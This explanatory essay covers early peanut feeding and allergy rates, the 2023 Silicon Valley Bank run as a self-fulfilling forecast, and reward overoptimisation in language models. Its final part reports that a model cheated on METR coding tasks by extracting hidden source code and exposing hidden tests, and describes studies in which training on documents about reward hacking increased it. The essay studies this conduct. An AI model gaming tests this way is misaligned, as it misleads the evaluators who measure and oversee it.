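After LEAP, American experts began to recommend early feeding for infants at high risk, and fuller guidelines followed in 2017. In *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues (2025) used health records from doctors' practices in several states to check whether diagnoses had changed. Among children up to three years old, peanut allergy fell from 0.79% in the group that entered the study in 2012–14 to 0.53% in 2015–17 and 0.45% in 2017–19, a 43% reduction overall. Food allergies of all kinds fell from 1.46% to 0.93%, a drop of about one child in 190. This is close to Gabryszewski's estimate that early feeding has prevented a food allergy in about one infant in 200.

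The estimate is right only if early feeding caused the whole decline, which a before-and-after comparison cannot establish. The researchers also ran a time-series analysis, which checks whether diagnoses fell after the guidelines by more than the earlier trend would predict, and it confirmed a decline. The decline is therefore less likely to be the continuation of an earlier fall, but another change at about the same time could still explain it. If doctors became more cautious about diagnosing an allergy from a skin or blood test alone, for example, recorded allergy would fall even if just as many children were allergic. HCPLive (2025) also quotes a warning that the practices may not represent the whole country, and a recommendation that later studies use allergy tests and supervised feeding.

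The decline in milk allergy is another reason for caution. The 2017 guidelines were about peanut, but Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) reports that milk allergy also fell, from 0.38% to 0.21%. That is a drop of about 45%, proportionally at least as large as the drop in peanut allergy. An editorial published with the study called the reason unclear. A general change in diagnosis could explain both declines, but it should also have reduced egg allergy, which hardly changed (0.6% to 0.56%). Perhaps parents who became less afraid of peanut also became less cautious about milk, though it would be odd for them not to do the same with eggs.

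Trials in infants who were not selected for high risk make it more plausible that some of the decline is real. *Prenatal, Perinatal and Postnatal Exposures and Clinical Factors of Food Allergy Prevention*, a 2026 review, describes two. In PreventADALL, a trial of 2,397 newborns, early feeding with peanut, egg, milk and wheat reduced food allergy. The other trial, EAT, found no significant benefit when it compared infants by the diet they were assigned. Among infants who kept to their assigned diet, food allergy affected 2.4% of those fed the foods early and 7.3% of the others. But infants who begin to react to a food are likely to stop eating it, which can distort this second comparison. LEAP's main analysis avoided that problem.

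*Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions*, another study of health records, reports that more infants have gone to emergency rooms with food reactions during the years of early feeding. Allergic children may be reacting at a younger age. A child who first eats peanut at five months instead of three years will have any first reaction in infancy, so infant visits could rise even while the total number of allergic children falls. To tell earlier reactions from a real increase in allergy, researchers would have to follow the same children for several years and count reactions at every age.

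## Silicon Valley Bank's attempt to avoid failure

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which said it served nearly half of America's venture-backed technology and life-science companies, announced a plan to strengthen its finances. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the morning after that. The plan did its damage by changing what depositors believed. They took it as a sign of trouble and withdrew their money, and no bank can pay most of its depositors at once. It is less clear whether SVB would have failed anyway.

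### From the announcement to the closure

SVB grew quickly while interest rates were low, as start-ups deposited the money they raised from investors. The group's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the whole industry, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review that the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published after the failure. SVB put much of the money into mortgage bonds from the government and its agencies. These had almost no risk of default, but most would not mature for ten years or more, and a bond with fixed payments loses value when new bonds pay more.

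SVB intended to hold the largest part of its bond portfolio, about $91 billion, until maturity. These bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced their market value by roughly 6.2%, or $5.6 billion. Accounting rules let a bank keep such bonds on its balance sheet at their original cost and disclose the losses separately, but if it sells some of them, it generally has to revalue the rest at market prices.

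SVB therefore looked safer than it was. Its main capital ratio, which compares the owners' money with the bank's assets weighted by risk, was 12% at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 10% at large banks. The ratio is a proxy for a bank's ability to absorb losses, but it hardly reflected the largest loss SVB faced. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* adds that SVB failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. In both areas, SVB changed its assumptions so that the measured risk fell, without fully dealing with the risk itself. This gaming could mislead people, including the bank's own managers.

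In 2022 investors put less money into start-ups, which began to draw on their savings at SVB, and the bank's deposits shrank. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of its bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to sell $2.25 billion of new shares. On paper the plan was sensible, because it would have left the bank with more cash and, after covering the loss, slightly more capital. SVB also lowered its forecasts for the year and disclosed that the rating agencies Moody's and S&P were considering action against it. On the same day Silvergate, a small bank popular with cryptocurrency firms, announced that it would close.

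Federal insurance covered deposits only up to $250,000, and 94% of SVB's deposits by value were uninsured. On 9 March clients asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, about a quarter of all deposits, according to California's bank regulator, the DFPI (2023). By the next morning SVB had told supervisors that it expected requests for more than $100 billion that day. Withdrawals over the two days would have taken about 85% of its deposits. SVB had neither the cash nor the collateral to pay, and the Californian regulator closed it before it could sell the new shares.

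### Why a run can confirm itself

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation of bank runs. Banks promise to repay depositors at any time but invest in things that take years to pay off. This arrangement is useful because people rarely know when they will need their money, and few need it on the same day. But a bank cannot repay everyone at once, so each depositor has a reason to watch whether others are withdrawing.

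Suppose that 100 depositors have $1 each in a bank that owns 100 assets. Each asset pays $1.10 next year, but only $0.80 if the bank has to sell it today. To repay one depositor today, the bank must sell 1.25 assets. After w withdrawals it has 100 − 1.25w assets left, and the 100 − w depositors who waited share what these pay next year:

amount for each depositor who waits = 1.1 × (100 − 1.25w) / (100 − w)

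| Withdrawals today | Assets sold | Each depositor who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.10 |
| 20 | 25 | $1.03 |
| 40 | 50 | $0.92 |
| 60 | 75 | $0.69 |
| 80 | 100 | nothing |

Depositors who wait get back at least their dollar only if 1.1(100 − 1.25w) is at least 100 − w, where w is the number of withdrawals. This simplifies to 0.375w ≤ 10, so w can be at most about 26.7. Waiting is therefore the better choice until the 27th withdrawal.

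If all the depositors expect the others to stay, they all stay, and each gets $1.10. If they all expect a run, each does best to join it, because the bank can raise only $80 and anyone who waits will get nothing. Either expectation proves correct if everybody shares it. The assets are the same in both cases, and nobody needs to be irrational or misinformed about them. (In Diamond and Dybvig's own version the bank can sell its assets early at cost, but it promises early withdrawers slightly more than that. The logic is the same.)

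The model does not determine which of the two outcomes will occur. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that almost anything could move depositors from one outcome to the other, including a bad earnings report or a run at another bank. On 8 March, SVB's depositors learned that their bank had forecast poor earnings and that another bank, Silvergate, was closing.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

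The bank example is one case of a more general problem. Let q be a public forecast and f(q) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The forecast is accurate only if

q = f(q)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. In the example, nobody withdraws if depositors expect 26 or fewer withdrawals, and everybody does if they expect 27 or more. A forecast of 40 withdrawals would be wrong because it would produce 100. Only 0 and 100 are fixed points.

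The American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of that name, which opens with a parable about a bank. Depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent, and their rush to withdraw makes it insolvent. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first. He also warned that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right. This makes real cases hard to recognise, since a bank that failed because people expected it to looks the same, once closed, as one whose failure people correctly foresaw.

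People's reactions to a public forecast can also make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this worry to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible for this reason. In 1954 Herbert Simon answered the same worry about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a similar answer for social events in general.

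Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help the underdog, so for every two points by which the forecast puts the candidate above 50%, one point of the vote moves to the opponent. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the result will be 55%. To be right, the pollster has to solve

q = 60 − 0.5(q − 50)

which gives about 56.7%. If voters instead prefer to join the winning side, the minus sign before the bracket becomes a plus and the accurate forecast is 70%.

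Simon showed that an accurate forecast always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast. If we plot the result against the forecast, the curve cannot start below 0% or end above 100%, so a curve without gaps must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. But the accurate forecast differs from what would have happened without it. In the second case the pollster adds ten points to the winner's share, and anyone who later compares the forecast with the result will find no error.

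The investor George Soros made reflexivity central to his theory of markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He described it with two functions: the situation shapes what people think, and their thinking shapes the situation. Unlike Simon, he was more interested in how this loop moves than in where it settles, and he doubted that it has to settle at all.

One of his examples is the American conglomerates of the 1960s. A conglomerate might earn $100 a year and have 100 shares, priced at $30 each because investors expect fast growth. It could issue about 33 new shares to buy another firm that also earns $100 but is worth only $1,000. It would then earn $200 on 133 shares, so earnings per share would rise from $1 to about $1.50, although neither business had improved. Investors who take this as proof of good management will bid the shares up, which makes the next purchase cheaper.

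SVB experienced the same loop in reverse. It needed to sell shares, so a fall in their price worsened its difficulties as well as reflecting them. At half the price, the bank would have had to issue twice as many shares to raise $2.25 billion, making the shares less attractive to buyers and the bank more likely to run short of money. Soros's account describes this spiral better than a fixed point does, but it provides no general way to predict whether a loop will strengthen or die out.

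### When an accurate forecast is undesirable

Machine learning researchers now study the same problem, which they call performative prediction. In one of Perdomo's examples, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances are below a threshold. The attention changes how those students do, so the prediction partly shapes the records used to check it.

A forecasting rule is stable if no other rule would better fit the records that result from using it. It is optimal if it has the smallest error when each rule is judged on the records its own use would produce. A rule can be stable without being optimal, because it may best describe the situation it helped create while another rule would have created a more predictable one.

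People may also want something other than accuracy from a forecast. In the bank example, an official can announce either that everybody will withdraw or that nobody will, and be perfectly accurate. Both forecasts are stable and optimal if judged on error alone. Perdomo notes that one can instead score a forecast by the outcome it brings about, and on that measure only the forecast that nobody will withdraw is optimal.

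Perdomo's main result is that well-calibrated forecasts can always be found, however people react to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Simon's proof required reactions to change smoothly with the forecast, but Perdomo's allows sudden jumps, such as when a counsellor acts only if a forecast crosses a threshold. Unlike Simon's, Perdomo's proof also provides an algorithm for finding the forecasts. The algorithm forecasts a long series of cases, and uses its past errors on similar cases to pick each forecast so that errors don't build up in one direction. The final forecaster chooses at random among the rules the algorithm used. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many cases.

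Such forecasts can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecast of 40% makes the chance 41%, and one of 60% makes it 59%, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number is right on average, because the chance is 51% in half the cases and about 49% in the other half.

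But this forecaster can predict each case no better than a coin toss. The average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any fixed forecast could produce here. A forecast of 0% would be off by one percentage point, but the event would then happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. A forecast of 100% would do equally well by making the event almost certain. Either forecast would make the outcome nearly predictable, while the calibrated forecast leaves it as uncertain as possible.

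The example is artificial, and it shows only that calibration can go badly wrong, not that it usually does. The method also needs many similar cases in which people react in the same way. A school may have these, and perhaps a developer whose language models learn from predictions about such models, but a bank fails only once. Correctly predicting the run on SVB does not show that it was unavoidable.

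### Was the bank already failing?

Historical evidence suggests that bank failures are less accidental than the run model implies. *Failing Banks* (2024), by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, examines American banks from 1863 to 2024, including more than 5,000 that failed. Those that failed typically had growing losses, less capital and more expensive funding in the years beforehand. Simple ratios from published accounts predicted failures well, even those that involved runs before deposit insurance existed. Creditors also recovered so little that most of the failed banks had probably been insolvent. Correia and colleagues conclude that runs on sound banks rarely caused failures.

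The evidence that bank failures are predictable is strong, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable. Analysts can use banks' accounts to identify which banks are most likely to fail, but not to tell whether a particular bank would have survived if its depositors had stayed. Damage from a hurried closure may also partly explain low recoveries after a bank fails.

The run model can accommodate most of these findings. If each asset pays a later and s if sold now, where s is less than a, the greatest number of withdrawals at which waiting still pays is

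w = 100 × (a − 1) / (a/s − 1)

| Asset pays later | Price if sold now | Withdrawals the bank can survive |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $1.00 | 100 |
| $1.10 | $0.80 | 26 |
| $1.02 | $0.80 | 7 |
| $0.98 | $0.80 | none |

The bank in the first row is safe from runs because it can sell its assets without a loss. The bank in the last row is insolvent, so each depositor should withdraw regardless of what the others do. For the banks in between, a run is possible but not certain, and the weaker the bank, the fewer withdrawals it takes to bring it down. Weak banks would therefore make up most of the failures even if depositors' beliefs decided which of them failed and when.

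SVB was near the bottom of this table. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on a "textbook case of mismanagement" in the cover letter to its review. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, a later review that the Federal Reserve commissioned from the consulting firm Starling attributed the failure to unrealised losses larger than the bank's capital, deposits prone to runs, and poor preparation for borrowing from the Federal Reserve. If SVB had sold all its assets at market prices, it probably could not have repaid its depositors in full.

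SVB did not have to sell all its bonds unless its depositors left. Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and colleagues explain in *Banking on Uninsured Deposits* (2023) that a bank's value includes what it saves by paying depositors less than the market rate. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and its bonds would sell for 94. If it pays 1% interest when the market rate is 4%, it saves 3 a year, and three years of these savings are worth about 8 today. The bank is therefore solvent if the depositors stay for three years, because it is worth 102, but insolvent if they leave now, because it is worth only 94. SVB could not count on much of this extra value, because many of its clients were already withdrawing money to pay their bills.

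Other banks had similar losses and survived. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB and about a tenth had less capital, yet only a handful of banks failed that year. SVB was much more unusual in its reliance on uninsured deposits, as only 1% of banks relied on them more. Its losses made it vulnerable, unlike the sound bank in Merton's parable, but it might have had years to recover if its depositors had had less to lose by waiting.

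### What the announcement added

Most of the bad news was public before the announcement on 8 March. SVB's accounts disclosed the losses on its bonds, and on 22 February the Financial Times drew attention to its large portfolio. Some investors had been betting against the shares since April 2022. Yet on 1 March twelve analysts recommended buying the shares, eleven holding them and one selling them, and the price stayed fairly stable until the announcement.

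Depositors learned from the announcement that the bank needed cash badly enough to accept a loss of $1.8 billion, and that it needed outside investors to make up for it. They also learned that other depositors now knew this. A start-up's finance director might have read about the losses in January and left the money where it was because nobody else seemed worried. After 8 March, the same director had to assume that hundreds of others were reading the same statement and wondering what the rest would do. In the run model, depositors then expect more withdrawals, even if the bank's assets have not changed.

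The depositors were also unusually well connected to one another. The Federal Reserve describes a network of venture-capital investors and technology firms that made coordinated withdrawals. Campbell, in *Crypto and VC firms led to SVB's failure, researchers say*, reports that researchers at Yale and in the Federal Reserve System reject the popular account that social media suddenly alarmed customers about losses and uninsured deposits.

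The role of social media in the run is still disputed. The 2023 review and the Californian regulator both attributed the run partly to it. The Conversation's *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* summarises a study which found that tweets mentioning the bank's stock symbol rose sharply at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, as the share price fell. Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, disputed this role when she announced the first findings of the Starling review in September 2026. The Tribune reports that 96% of the online discussion came after the failure had become inevitable. PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (2026) attributes this challenge to a separate analysis, not to the review.

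Both sets of figures can be correct. A few early messages among large investors could matter more than thousands of later comments, so the share of posts that came late is a poor measure of the early posts' influence. The early tweets may just as well have been a reaction to the falling share price as a cause of withdrawals. Neither count would include private messages or phone calls.

The Starling review may also add little new evidence, despite being recent. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes its initial report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. In a letter to Bowman, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed the looser rules of 2019. The 2023 review had partly blamed those rules for weak supervision, but the Starling review found that they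 were not to blame. This dispute is about why supervisors acted slowly, and hardly affects the evidence that the bank was weak.

Whether the plan backfired depends on what would have happened without it. SVB might have raised the money privately and announced the loss only after receiving it, or borrowed against its bonds if it had prepared to. But its deposits were already falling, and a downgrade by the rating agencies could have caused the same alarm a few weeks later. Waiting for the bonds to recover would not have worked that year, since long-term interest rates were higher in October 2023 than in early March. Silvergate's closure on the same day as SVB's announcement makes the announcement's effect even harder to isolate.

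The announcement almost certainly determined when the run began and probably made it faster. SVB may well have failed in 2023 anyway, but an action can backfire even when the feared outcome was already likely. If the announcement raised the chance of failure from a hypothetical 70% to nearly 100%, the plan backfired even though most of the risk had other causes.

### Promises that work by being believed

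Other attempts to prevent a panic have succeeded because people believed they would work. In the example of the 100 depositors, suppose the government guarantees everyone's dollar. A depositor who waits now gets at least $1 however many others withdraw, so nobody has a reason to run and "everybody runs" is no longer a fixed point. If nobody runs, the assets pay $1.10 and the guarantee costs nothing. Diamond and Dybvig offered this as the main argument for deposit insurance.

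American bank failures fell sharply when federal deposit insurance began in 1934, but they would have fallen a good deal without it. About 9,000 banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, while only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Many of the weakest banks had already gone by then, and in March 1933 the government had closed every bank and allowed only those it considered sound to reopen promptly.

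The British mortgage lender Northern Rock is a closer comparison, because the same bank went from partial insurance to a full guarantee within days. In September 2007 savers formed long queues at its branches after news that the Bank of England would lend it emergency funds. As at SVB, an attempt to keep the bank going showed depositors that it needed help. British deposit insurance then covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so a saver with £35,000 could lose £3,300 and had reason to queue. On 17 September the government guaranteed the existing deposits, and the queues soon disappeared even though the bank's loans had not improved.

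On 12 March, two days after SVB's closure, the authorities promised to repay all its depositors, including those above the $250,000 limit, but this came too late to save the bank. TRT World's *Silicon Valley Bank caretaker urges fleeing clients to move deposits back* reports that Tim Mayopoulos, head of the bank that regulators set up to succeed SVB, asked clients to return their money, saying this was the best way to support the new bank's future. The old management had also asked clients for confidence, but with the guarantee in place, clients risked nothing by keeping their money at the bank.

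The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans against their bonds, and valued them at face value instead of market price. In the run model this raises s toward 1, so a solvent bank can survive more withdrawals. Despite these measures, First Republic, another bank with many uninsured deposits, lost about $100 billion to withdrawals and failed on 1 May.

The guarantee in the example is free, but the insurance fund lost an estimated $20 billion on SVB, because a promise to depositors cannot make up for bad assets. Insurance may also make bank failures more likely in the long run, since insured depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with their money. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit insurance, especially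 where regulation and legal institutions were weak. Some of this correlation may arise because countries with fragile banks are more inclined to adopt insurance. But the result is consistent with insurance encouraging risk while also preventing runs.

In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) made a similar promise to the bond markets. A government with large debts can face a kind of run too. If it owes as much as the country earns in a year, an interest rate of 2% eventually costs it 2% of national income, and a rate of 7% costs it 7%. Lenders will accept 2% if they expect repayment, which makes repayment easy, but they will demand 7% if they fear a default, which makes a default more likely. In July 2012 the interest rate implied by the market price of Spain's existing ten-year bonds rose above 7%.

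On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of short-term government bonds from countries that accepted the conditions of a rescue programme. It never bought any bonds under this scheme. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (2014) that the announcements reduced interest rates on two-year Italian and Spanish bonds by about two percentage points. German and French rates hardly changed, so a general fall in European interest rates does not explain the result. Their estimate is less informative about the following years, when those governments were also cutting their deficits and Europe was setting up joint supervision of its banks.

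Like the inflation targets that keep expectations steady, the ECB's promise to buy bonds worked in large part because investors believed it. They had a reason to, since the ECB can create euros and could have bought the bonds even if every investor had doubted that it would. SVB could not carry out its plan unless investors bought its shares, and by 9 March the announcement had frightened them away.

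## Language models trained toward a reward and on text about feared behaviour

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, toward a reward, which is a number that stands in for human approval. Training a model too hard toward the reward can make its answers worse while their scores keep rising. Models also learn from text warning that AI systems will cheat or deceive, and some researchers suspect that these warnings make such behaviour more likely. Researchers can test both effects by training the same model several times and changing one thing each time.

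### How a learned reward works

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any document but often gives unhelpful answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, many times over. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a question by predicting human approval.

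The developers then use the scores to improve the answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

Researchers measure how far either method has changed the answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

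KL = average of log(new probability / original probability)

The divergence is an average over the answers the new model gives. Suppose the original model chose evenly among 100 answers and the new model chooses evenly among the best 10. Each of those 10 is now ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers.

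### A score that rises and then falls

To find out when a higher reward stops meaning a better answer, researchers need to know how good thousands of answers are, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the first systematic measurement of the effect, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model instead of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and recorded the scores from both reward models.

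The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score is zero, these formulas fit the results:

gold score for best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score for reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and β how strongly further optimisation hurts. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory, and the second formula cannot hold for very small changes because its slope is infinite at zero. But they chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

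With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives these scores:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 24 million answers would be no better than choosing the best of six. Nobody would generate that many, but reinforcement learning can move a model a long way, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Reinforcement learning also diverges further than choosing the best of n answers for the same gain or loss, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

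With larger reward models, the gold score began to fall later. β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. The second formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Penalising the model for moving far from the original, as developers often do, worked much like stopping early in these experiments and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

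Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself, because the expected gold score would then keep rising with the reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mostly extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If so, collecting new comparisons as the answers change should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final score.

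The experiment establishes cause more firmly than most studies of targets can, because the researchers knew the gold score with and without the optimisation. But the gold judge was a model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what people want. The researchers mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

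### What more data can and cannot buy

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4, another language model, as the judge and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. A correction that discouraged long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

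Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, so the most the developer can learn from them is which of those is best. The best of m draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log m) above the average, which grows very slowly with m. If every answer is relevant, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by only about 40%.

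Developers can also use the limit to estimate how far to optimise. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the relevant data, optimising further cannot increase the maximum gain and may produce the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because the limit applies to the gain, it doesn't predict how much answer quality will fall when a developer optimises too far.

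### When large errors are common

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result about heavy-tailed errors, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explains one way strict selection can do harm. Suppose we keep only answers that score at least 10. An answer of true quality 0 gets through only if its error is at least 10, and an answer of true quality 1 gets through only if its error is at least 9.

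| Type of error | Average score of the worse answer | Average score of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 10.10 | 10.11 |
| Exponential | 11 | 11 |
| Power law | 15 | 14.5 |

When errors follow a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 1), they barely exceed the minimum needed, and the better answer still scores slightly higher. Exponential errors exceed any minimum by the same average amount, here 1, so the scores don't indicate quality. Under the power law in the table, errors above a minimum average one and a half times that minimum. The worse answer needs the larger error, so it ends up with the higher score.

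When errors follow a power law, even a close correlation between proxy and outcome does little to make strict selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a correlation of 0.99 may justify selecting the top 14% of cases, but nothing stricter. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

They suspect that heavy tails are more likely when an algorithm changes the people it serves. In their simulation, a recommender learns from what users say they like, but users' tastes drift toward whatever it has shown them. The test used to choose among recommenders underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, delivered only 986, while the best version delivered 56,539. The simulation is too simple to be evidence about real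 platforms, but it shows how selecting on a good proxy can pick one of the cases where the proxy is most wrong.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can also defeat the usual penalty on KL divergence. Suppose one in 100 million of the original model's answers receives a mistaken reward of 10,000. If training raises that rate to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, yet the divergence is only about 0.01 and the other answers are no better. When errors follow a bell curve, extreme rewards are so rare that making them common requires an enormous divergence.

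The two public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The researchers searched for text with unusually high rewards, but a language model that produced the best of this text 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, with a divergence of about 13.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit, but the gold scores in the OpenAI experiment fell. The independence assumption probably fails, since a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worst case in which errors depend on quality and follow a power law, and there the outcome falls faster when the tail is thinner.

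### Cheating on METR's tasks

In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that stronger ones might not follow the same formulas. By 2026, cheating was common enough to spoil an important measurement, the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

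In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code into its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

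| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a flaw in a test as the ability to do the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

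We cannot tell from these results why the model cheated. Developers often reward coding models for passing tests, and a model can earn that reward by getting around the tests, so training may well have taught it to cheat. But METR had no version of the model trained without such rewards for comparison, and it notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often models cheat.

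METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It praised OpenAI for not penalising suspicious statements in the model's written reasoning, because penalising them could teach a model to hide its intentions. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Aiming to reduce visible misbehaviour could therefore lower the number of recorded cases without making the model behave any better.

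### Could warnings about AI fulfil themselves?

People write about AI systems that deceive their makers partly to prevent such deception. Developers then train new models on text that includes these articles. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner proposed that a model trained to predict such text may come to behave as the text describes. If he is right, warnings about AI could contribute to the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Turner called this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people who build or use the system.

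A pretrained language model can imitate many kinds of writer or character. When a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant, it has to predict what an AI assistant would do, based on what people have written about AI assistants. If most of those descriptions involve scheming machines, the model may predict scheming. As in the bank run, a widely shared expectation helps to produce the result, but here the expectation enters the system through its training data.

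### Training on documents about cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes a preliminary test published in January 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers had a language model write two collections of documents about Claude, one in which it often hacked its rewards and one in which it never did. The documents discussed reward hacking without giving examples to copy. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other and gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating.

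| Share of responses with reward hacking | Before | After documents saying Claude never does it | After documents saying Claude often does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL research model | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

Both collections mentioned reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the subject cannot explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. Two of the other models did not fully follow this pattern. One did not hack more after reading that Claude often does, and the other, which often gave incoherent answers, did not hack less after reading the favourable documents.

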